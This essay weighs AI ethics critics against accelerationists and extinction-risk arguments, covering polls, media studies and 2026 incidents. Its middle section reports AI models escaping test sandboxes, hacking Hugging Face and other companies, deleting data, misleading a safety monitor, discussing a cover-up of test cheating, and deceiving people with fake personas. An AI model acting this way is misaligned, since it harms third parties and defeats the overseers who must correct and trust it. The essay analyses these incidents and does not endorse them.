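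Sacks applied the idea to a single company, Anthropic. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his charge that it was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that hurt startups. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. On the March podcast, Sacks conceded that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to keep out competitors, in which case "capture" would be an odd term for its strategy.

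Gebru means that companies use talk of superintelligence to escape existing laws, while Sacks means that a company uses it to get new laws that bind everyone else. Both might oppose a federal license for the largest models, Sacks because startups could not afford it and Gebru because the companies' own experts would help write the test. They would almost certainly disagree about a law making companies pay for biased decisions.

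Accelerationists can also be accused of financial self-interest. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says that Sacks, who has extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, has steered federal policy to the industry's benefit. Andreessen's firm would also gain if the startups it owns faced fewer rules. Neither man's interest makes his argument wrong, but he can't reasonably dismiss critics because a think tank pays them and expect readers to ignore his own investments.

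The two camps overlap most closely on donors. On September 18, 2026, two writers with very different politics linked Anthropic to effective altruism. Strom (2026), writing for the conservative site HotAir in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, presented Bankman-Fried as a financial backer of the company, as Gebru had in 2022. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and worried that Anthropic's stock market debut would bring the movement many billions of dollars.

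Some of Torres's evidence concerns the movement's conduct. Its leaders praised Bankman-Fried's modest life while he flew on private jets, and one of its organizations bought an $18.5 million mansion in Oxfordshire. Torres compares them to televangelists. The complaint of hypocrisy is fair whether or not AI is dangerous. Torres also calls Amodei one of the first effective altruists. Amodei now denies any link, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

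There seems to be no documented case of Andreessen or Sacks citing Gebru or Torres as an authority, or of Gebru or Torres citing either investor in support. Some writers on the left have used the administration's attacks as an occasion for their own. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), published five days after Torres's article, took up Trump's complaint about doomerism and said the movement had far worse excesses. Futrelle had recently told readers of the same magazine to be afraid of AI, so he plainly did not think the danger was a hoax. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), a student newspaper article, moves directly from a Pentagon-linked post against effective altruism to an explanation of TESCREAL. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in The New Republic, argued that the movement had given the Silicon Valley elite a justification for oligarchy,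 which is close to the opposite of Sacks's complaint that the movement stands in the industry's way.

### Whose remedy does the Techdirt essay serve?

Weiss-Blatt comes closest to connecting the two camps. Sacks, a White House adviser, cited her research on donors, but not her Techdirt essay *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, which relies heavily on an academic criticism of transhumanism. That criticism, a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, argues that effective altruism addressed two audiences from the start. It says the public and new recruits heard about global poverty, while the core members were concerned with existential risk from AI and a transhumanist agenda. Gleiberman's account of the movement's origins is a lot like Gebru and Torres's.

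Weiss-Blatt's evidence is mostly the members' own posts. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that, for anyone who takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, preventing it is far more important than relieving poverty. A year later Yudkowsky said that the rest of effective altruism mattered only to the extent that it brought people into "the actual plot". The Centre for Effective Altruism described a funnel that ran from "audience" through four more levels to "leadership", and wrote in 2018 that getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone one step along. Also in 2018, Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer program on rationality, said the structure somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church", though he added that he was exaggerating.

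These posts are good evidence that influential members ranked AI above poverty and thought it unwise to say so in public. They do not quite prove Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors. Members argued about it on open forums, several objected, and a 2019 guide told organizers to mention a range of causes so newcomers would not feel tricked. People can also change their minds after hearing an argument, and the movement's 2017 survey found that new members often started with poverty and took up other causes later.

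The same posts are evidence against the theory that extinction talk began as marketing. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that making AI part of the movement's public face would be "shooting yourself in the foot". People who invent a danger to attract money do not usually worry that mentioning it will drive donors away. A company could still have found the fear useful after ChatGPT made AI fashionable.

This history does not favor any particular law. A reader could conclude that the donors should go back to buying malaria nets, or that they should fund research on bias. Weiss-Blatt turns to policy only near the end, where she objects that effective altruists lobby for strict licensing, limits on open models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. She also accuses them of seeking "pervasive surveillance". AI ethics researchers use "surveillance" for what AI systems do to the public, whereas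 she means surveillance used to control AI development. She does not discuss wrongful arrests, the workers who label data, or biased medical software.

Her argument therefore mostly supports the remedy accelerationists favor. Open models are the exception, because many AI ethics researchers share her worry that restrictions would leave a few companies in control. She and Gebru disagree about liability. A critic like Torres could still use nearly all of the essay's evidence and leave out the paragraph on lobbying.

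### What a lawmaker hears

A legislator who read Maréchal and Andreessen in full could easily tell them apart, but few legislators have time to do that, and short versions of their arguments are much more alike. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news report on effective altruists in Washington, opens with the remark that "some observers" think the movement has become "a cult obsessed with the coming AI doomsday", and those observers could be from either camp.

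Nobody seems to have tested whether lawmakers confuse the two demands. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what the speaker wants the government to do. Gebru would say it should hold AI companies liable, and Sacks would say it should mostly leave safety to them.

The confusion would hurt AI ethics critics more than accelerationists. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the administration's campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation, and reports fears that the campaign could break up an emerging agreement on AI rules. An accelerationist succeeds if a lawmaker hears "cult" and drops a bill. An AI ethics critic still has to persuade the same lawmaker to write another one, and by then the lawmaker may be suspicious of anyone who warns about AI.

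## Whether extinction concern rests on faith or evidence

People call something a distraction when it gets attention it doesn't deserve. A doctor who leaves a patient with a broken wrist to treat someone having a heart attack, for example, is not distracted. Critics who call extinction talk a distraction are therefore assuming that the danger is very small, or that worrying about it does little good. This is the fourth step of their argument, the claim that money and time would do more good if spent on present-day harms.

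If the danger of extinction is substantial and people can reduce it, giving it attention is a way of setting priorities, even when another cause gets fewer resources. The people served by that cause may still be reasonably angry. But a critic would have to show that the priorities are wrong, which takes evidence about both dangers.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that evidence. Suppose a $100 million research program lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If the reduction is one in a billion, it saves eight lives at $12.5 million each, and Detroit's new rule on facial recognition looks like a much better use of the money. Even a large danger would not justify the cost if research couldn't reduce it, and nobody has measured how much research reduces this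 one.

### Low probability and checkpoints

Most versions of the distraction argument assume, without saying so, that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defend this assumption openly in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a response to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that listed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle cause human extinction, but they think this is too unlikely to belong on that list.

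Some critics compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God even if his existence is very doubtful, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so avoiding it outranks every ordinary concern. The comparison is a good objection to anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is minuscule and wants to spend heavily on preventing it anyway, but it doesn't apply to people who, like Hubinger, think the danger is large and near.

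They also compare AI with asteroids. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on the problem because an impact is so improbable. We know it is improbable because astronomers spent decades finding nearly all the big asteroids that come near Earth and calculating their orbits. No one has comparable data on AI, so the example supports funding research before deciding that a danger is low.

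Richards and colleagues also say what would change their minds, which few people on either side do. They describe "checkpoints" that AI would have to pass before it could kill everyone. For instance, machines would have little reason to treat people as a drain on resources until mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories could all run without human workers. AI would also need control over weapons of mass destruction or some other means of killing on that scale. People would see these changes coming and could respond.

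The checkpoints make their position testable, but they protect people only if someone is watching and willing to stop. An AI might persuade people to build the power stations or deploy the weapons. Richards and colleagues answer that working on today's AI scams is the best defense against such manipulation. That work would probably help, but it may not be enough against an AI much more persuasive than a scammer. A warning five years ahead would also come too late if making superhuman AI safe takes twenty years of research.

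Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors argue that research on extinction should not be a global priority, but they don't want it to end. They expect some of it to be useful soon, such as work on detecting manipulation. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so a reader who distrusts industry warnings has the same reason to check his reassurance.

### What a belief's origin can show

The charge of faith can be used to avoid estimating the danger, on the grounds that people believe in it for bad reasons. Gebru made an argument of this kind in an interview with Duran. She said that fear of AI reminded her of billionaires' bunkers and their worry about paying guards once money is worthless. In her view, billionaires are so privileged that they "can't think of anything else in the world attacking them". This may well explain why the idea appeals to them, but it doesn't show how large the danger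 is.

*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, answers their point about longtermism's roots in eugenics by noting that a eugenicist also founded Planned Parenthood. The reviewer adds that pointing out a trade-off between present and future people is no reason to favor either. Both points are correct, but the reviewer is inconsistent about judging beliefs by their source. He tells readers to take the danger seriously because two winners of computer science's highest prize do. Their expertise is in building neural networks, which is only partly relevant to forecasting human extinction.

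Prophecies of the end of the world have all been wrong so far, but their record could not look otherwise, because nobody would be around to record a correct one. A fairer test is how well the people making such predictions forecast smaller things. Climate scientists have earned trust this way, because their models predicted warming that later happened. AI researchers have a worse record, because they have been promising humanlike machines since the 1960s. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, stresses that most of the AI industry's predictions have been wrong, and concludes that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Their jobs can bias them in either direction, since someone with shares in an AI company can profit from exaggerating its product's power or from playing down its dangers.

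The charge can show only that agreement within a community is weaker evidence than it seems if the community recruits people who already fear AI and its donors prefer to fund work that supports that fear. People who read the same book and debated it on the same forum did not form their views independently. This is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the community. By 2026, some had come from a company whose servers an AI had attacked, a government testing institute and a police department.

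### The incidents of 2026

Bender and Hanna wrote in 2025 that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios was "thin", or even nonexistent. At the time, the case for them rested mostly on theory and on misbehavior that researchers had provoked in laboratories. Bender and colleagues repeated the judgment in September 2026, when there was much more evidence to consider.

Hugging Face made the July break-in public on July 16, when it announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack to cheat on a test, Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. Because the victim detected and announced the attack first, the whole affair is hard to explain as a publicity stunt, though OpenAI could still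 have used it to its advantage afterward.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases. Meta and Google confirmed others. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) lists Meta's models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic and mentions an official investigation by Alabama. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*.

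The most detailed public account is from Anthropic, which in September assessed four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
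- An internal research model broke into an unrelated outside system, then stopped when it recognized that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, as is usual in such tests.

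Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. It found the fourth in August, then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This suggests such behavior is rare in Anthropic's own testing, but it doesn't measure how often the behavior would occur elsewhere, because most of those transcripts gave the models no chance to attack anyone.

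### What Anthropic judged misaligned

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. By September the company had changed its mind and thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

Two experiments on Mythos 5 helped change the diagnosis. In one, researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. In the other, researchers showed pieces of the same evidence to separate copies of the model that had not been working on the task. Those copies were much more likely than the model doing the task to conclude that the systems were real.

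The model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". Anthropic calls the other fault "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could hurt someone. Opus 4.7 showed recklessness most plainly. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the attack was allowed, and rarely questioned that assumption. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring because it carried on in most reruns.

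Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, no coordination between copies of a model, and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. These findings matter because a model that hides what it is doing is much closer to what safety researchers fear than one that is openly reckless.

They have limits, though. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Its reasoning also misled a monitoring system that Anthropic tested on the incident afterward, which is a problem whether or not the model intended it. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the claims about a simulation, and about half when researchers removed those claims.

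The assessment also leaves out a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, again of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the model was deliberately given internet access in that test. According to a Politico report copied into the forum thread *Yep We have AI Under Control*, it created fake online personas and tried to trick human programmers into helping with a cyberattack. This is still deception, although deceiving strangers is different from hiding evidence from one's supervisors.

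Anthropic was investigating itself, and it already believed its conclusion that AI development needs careful pacing. It gave METR, an outside research group, access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. But METR is part of the AI safety community, so a skeptic could reasonably want investigators with other backgrounds as well.

### Loss of control or negligence

Many safety researchers see the incidents as early, small losses of control. One safety advocate told KQED that the attack on Hugging Face was the first very big case of a highly capable model breaking out and harming a third party. In *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, Nolan (2026) reported that experts considered it a wake-up call and expected worse.

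Gebru rejects describing AI systems as if they make decisions. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked in a September interview with Wired, which Moskovitz (2026) quoted on Mastodon. She said that after a collapse, people ask who built such a flimsy bridge, and nobody analyzes whether the bridge was ethical or sentient. She also noted that builders need permits. Some journalists also questioned this language. In *‘Going rogue’*, Kamal Ahmed (2026) asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people.

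The comparison to a bridge is right about responsibility. If a company's product breaks into someone's servers, the company should answer for it, and the word "rogue" can make the company sound like another victim. But a bridge that has been propped up does not look for another way to fall. A dog may be a better comparison. Its owner can be held liable for a bite without anyone denying that the dog did the biting, and owners also need to know something about how dogs behave.

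In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the artist and researcher Salvaggio (2026) makes the most detailed case that OpenAI was negligent, describing what happened as "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" He bases his case on OpenAI's own technical report and METR's investigation. He mainly argues that OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards, left a route to the internet open, and given the models seemingly impossible tasks with no way to quit. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 puzzles, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from that group.

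He also objects to the impression that 1,200 agents formed a conspiracy. They were mostly copies of one model, so running them together was a chance "to make one mistake 1,000 times". This usefully corrects headlines about AI civilizations, but it isn't very comforting, because a company that runs thousands of copies of a flawed model can repeat the flaw thousands of times before anyone notices.

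Salvaggio quotes a note in which one agent recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He attributes this to the impossible task, probably correctly. It also fits the safety researchers' account, since the agent identified the limit and went past it anyway.

A later experiment by Anthropic helps separate the two explanations. Its researchers built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, with an impossible task and a way out. None of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested attacked the simulated company, but a version they had trained to be more willing to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. If the impossible task and the way out were enough to cause the attack, the ordinary models should have attacked at least sometimes. This suggests that a model's training matters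 as well as its surroundings, though the result is tentative because the simulation was much simpler than the real event.

But companies also choose how to train their models. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when it ran into a legitimate obstacle. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably helped make the model unusually misaligned. A critic can accurately say that Anthropic put convenience ahead of safety, and a safety researcher can point out that its tests failed to reveal how misaligned the model was.

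Several experts combine the readings. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member known for her work on AI safety, blamed companies for "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The computer scientist Justin Cappos said in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their makers train them otherwise, and that competition gives companies little reason to add safety controls voluntarily. TechSpot reported that Anthropic admitted to a "failure of operational security" and acknowledged that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

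*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, likewise calls the affair a major security failure that has real implications, even though OpenAI turned it into publicity. It compares the models to genies, which grant wishes in ways the wisher did not want.

### What the two readings predict and recommend

If the critics are right, incidents should result from carelessness. They should mostly stop once companies isolate their tests, and both small and large models should cause them. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. *Anthropic Is Banishing Its Model Evals From the Internet* (Pearl, 2026) describes another case that fits, in which the lightweight model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during an evaluation.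 This can be explained without a theory of superintelligence, because the model's task was to perform examples of things people do on randomly chosen web pages, and the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

If the safety researchers are right, incidents should continue after companies have closed the obvious gaps, because more capable models can find gaps that nobody knew about. OpenAI's autumn pause is some evidence for this. Its research model reached the internet two months after the Hugging Face attack, when the company had every reason to be careful, though it may have been careless again.

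Anthropic's tests of newer models don't fit either prediction neatly. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. In a different test, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its test environment. So the behavior does not always get worse with each new model, and better training appears to reduce it. But the simulations were designed to provoke bad behavior, and the newer models caused severe harm only when they said, correctly, that the situation was fake. Their behavior on the real internet could be better or worse.

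The two sides agree more on remedies than on explanations. Gebru's mention of permits implies that someone outside the company should inspect the structure before the public uses it. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, written from the safety side, recommends outside auditors for AI systems that companies use internally, mandatory logs for untested models and public reports of serious incidents. An investigator needs those logs whether the cause was a careless engineer or a model that ignored its limits. Both explanations also support isolating test environments and making companies pay for the damage.

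They disagree about what else is necessary. Safety researchers want more work on alignment, since isolation will sometimes fail, and many of them want slower development. Someone who thinks the problem is ordinary negligence may see little need for a new science of machine motives. Salvaggio made a stronger objection in November, on Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026). He discussed how the story of all-powerful AI, and the rules that companies propose in response, limit the push for real solutions to AI's harms. That is a good reason to look closely at who drafts the rules, but not to oppose outside audits, since companies would have trouble turning those into advertising if the auditors could publish what they found.

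### From a break-in to extinction

The incidents are evidence for one part of the case for extinction risk much more than for the rest. They show that capable models sometimes harm outsiders while pursuing a task, against their makers' wishes and for many hours. People predicted this long before it happened. Anyone who doubted that AI systems would act this way outside a contrived experiment should take the prediction, and the people who made it, more seriously. It is no longer fair to call the evidence for that part "nonexistent", and calling it "thin" is harder to defend than it was in 2025.

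The incidents do not show that a model could kill everyone, or that it would try. The models stole data and damaged records, but they did not acquire weapons, factories or a way to keep running without people. By the standard of Richards and colleagues, they passed none of the main checkpoints. Anthropic's models were trying to complete the exercises they had been given. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and discuss a cover-up, which is more worrying, but they wanted to hide that they had cheated on a test.

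No one can derive a probability of extinction from the four break-ins either. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% depends on judgments about how capable AI will become, how fast, and whether alignment research can keep up, and the break-ins don't settle any of these. A reader could accept every finding in Anthropic's assessment and still put the chance at 0.1% or 30%.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims about language models, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 in his article *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He also wrote that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, and that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse. He defended Coxon against attacks on his character and thought some of his claims were true, some speculative and some outside his expertise.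 In Marcus's view, for example, Coxon could testify about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but he could not know from working there whether humanity would survive the next five years.

More direct evidence of extinction risk would be, for example, a model escaping from a properly isolated system, keeping itself running elsewhere and resisting attempts to shut it down. If companies isolated their systems well and nothing like this happened as models became far more capable, that would be evidence for the skeptics.

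## Whether extinction warnings reduce public concern about present harms

Warnings about extinction could make people care less about wrongful arrests, even if the danger of extinction is real. Researchers can test part of this claim by showing people the warnings and then asking how much they worry about bias.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

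In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third used all three questions. Reading the extinction headlines changed the average ratings as follows:

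| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 below them remained clearly significant after the adjustment. The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, as expected if the complements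 argument is right.

The drop of 0.42 is the one result that fits the distraction argument. After the adjustment, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance, and the third experiment found a small difference in the other direction. But the third experiment was not an exact repeat, because its participants were all American, while half of those in the second were British. If the drop happened mainly among Britons, the third experiment would not have shown it. Given the margin of error, the third experiment's figures are also consistent with a difference anywhere from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one is possible.

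In the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely to happen. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential catastrophe could end humanity. Perhaps some people were rating how real each outcome felt.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her finding helps those who warn of extinction, but on social media she called their worry "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected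 to that phrase but welcomed her finding.

### From one reader to years of coverage

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to groups at random, so they can attribute differences between the groups to the headlines. But their experiments measure how individual readers respond within minutes of seeing five headlines, while critics mostly worry about the effect of years of coverage on society.

By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had already made people less concerned about bias, they would have done so in every group, and the experiments could not have detected the effect.

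The questionnaire also reminded participants of the harms it asked about, so it could miss the effect of distraction, which usually keeps a subject from coming up at all. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while an editor with one front page or a campaign group with one lawyer has to choose. The experiments did not include editors or campaign groups.

### Which AI risks Americans rank first

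Polls cover a longer period than the experiments, but they can't isolate the effect of the warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that in September 2026, soon after Coxon's resignation, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

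In a survey of Americans that Anthropic published in 2026, 64% worried about job loss, 56% about losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation, The Decoder reported. An AI that destroys civilization came last, at 27%. These results suggest that Anthropic's warnings have done little to crowd out other worries.

The gap between 73% and 27% probably comes from how the questions were asked. Quinnipiac asked about one danger by itself, while Anthropic's figures come from a longer list of fears. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that wording affected the answers. For example, many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one. How people rank their worries is therefore more informative than any single percentage, and extinction usually ranks low. When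 the polling firm YouGov asked about technology in general in March 2026, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

Other worries about AI have mostly grown along with fear of extinction, whereas they should have shrunk if that fear displaced them. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March, and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI. Fewer people in the later YouGov poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, but Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share expecting fewer job opportunities in general rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

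The biggest recent jump in general concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and has barely changed since. ChatGPT's rise and the extinction statement both came between those two surveys, so the poll can't show which of them caused the increase.

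Worry about AI ending humanity has changed the most among liberals. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who worried about it rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals are probably also the most receptive audience for AI ethics, so if extinction fear is displacing concern about bias anywhere, the effect should show up among them. A pollster could check this by asking the same liberals about both dangers every few months.

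Critics could fairly object that these polls measure the wrong present-day harms. Job loss, the top fear, is partly a forecast. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. asked people to rate 16 concerns, and misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. The harm to the Kenyan workers who labeled violent text for OpenAI has no obvious place on such lists, and a person can rank misinformation far above extinction without having heard of those workers.

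### How much of the news is about extinction

Critics often blame the press. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that many computer scientists complain in private about coverage obsessed with "killer robots". It also cites Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that puts extinction claims first. Such stories are easy to find but seem to be a small part of the coverage.

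The largest count of news coverage is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They identified 16,312 English-language online news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported at least one negative effect of AI. An article could count in several categories. Societal risks, such as economic harm and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and risks to legal and other rights in 32.9%. Discrimination alone appeared in 13%, while existential risks, which include extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24%.

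Environmental harm appeared in only 1.86%, about a quarter of the figure for existential risk. People who worry about data centers' energy and water use therefore had a better case that their concern was neglected than people who worry about bias. But these figures don't show that attention to extinction displaced attention to environmental harm.

The percentages are rough because the language model that sorted the articles put about 15% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues also couldn't collect roughly three quarters of the articles they sought because of paywalls and dead links, and the missing articles probably include many from newspapers that lawmakers read. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) fills some of that gap with a study of three prominent American dailies. It found that their coverage was cautious in tone and emphasized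 everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures.

The category names can also mislead. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers who studied the 27 countries, compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-wing outlets' articles about AI's harms and 24.9% of left-wing outlets'. But the right-wing examples included Google's Gemini drawing the founding fathers as people of color, while the left-wing examples included biased mortgage algorithms and the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant. More stories like the Gemini one would do little for the people AI ethics researchers are trying to help.

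Both counts by Allaham and colleagues average over nearly three years, so a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated the news would barely affect the results. The counts also end almost two years before Coxon resigned.

### The record of 2023

In a 2023 blog post, an AI governance researcher examined five kinds of evidence on whether that spring's extinction warnings had hurt work on present-day harms. Swoboda and colleagues later relied on this post.

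The researcher looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded a group that campaigns against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, which the researcher counted as some evidence of crowding out. The organizers had said that existing international and national processes were better places to deal with bias.

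The researcher also looked at Google searches. Search interest in well-known AI ethics advocates and organizations was mostly as high during and after the burst of warnings as before it, and searches for "algorithmic bias" rose. The researcher then tried to separate the effect of extinction news from the effect of growing interest in AI generally. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero, though extinction news seemed to moderately increase searches for Buolamwini's group and to reduce searches for copyright by about the same amount.

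The third kind of evidence was advocates' Twitter followings. Critics of extinction talk gained followers faster during and after that spring, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender had sudden jumps. The fourth was funding. Several AI ethics groups, including Gebru's institute, received major grants after the warnings.

Finally, the post considered environmentalism. People who worry about AI extinction sometimes point out that campaigners against overfishing don't call climate change a distraction. The researcher didn't think this comparison proved much, because few environmentalists care only about current damage. Rich countries did start to worry about climate change after they had reduced air pollution, but they might have reduced it even faster without the new worry.

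The researcher considered each kind of evidence weak but thought that the evidence as a whole gave "some reason" to doubt the distraction argument. In the post, the researcher acknowledged that the statistical model of searches was not accurate and that grantmaking can take many months to respond to a change in mood. The researcher also disclosed working closer to AI safety than to AI ethics.

Some of this evidence is out of date. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, for instance. The follower counts were never very good evidence, because an advocate can become famous for arguing about extinction. Someone who followed Bender in June 2023 to watch her mock people who fear extinction was not necessarily paying attention to facial recognition.

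### Why extinction messages have not mobilized people

Some of the best evidence that extinction warnings have not taken hold with the public comes from people who want the public to be concerned. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that telling people AI could cause human extinction has not produced a lasting movement. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues agree that AI could do this, and they want governments to act. They work for groups that include the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

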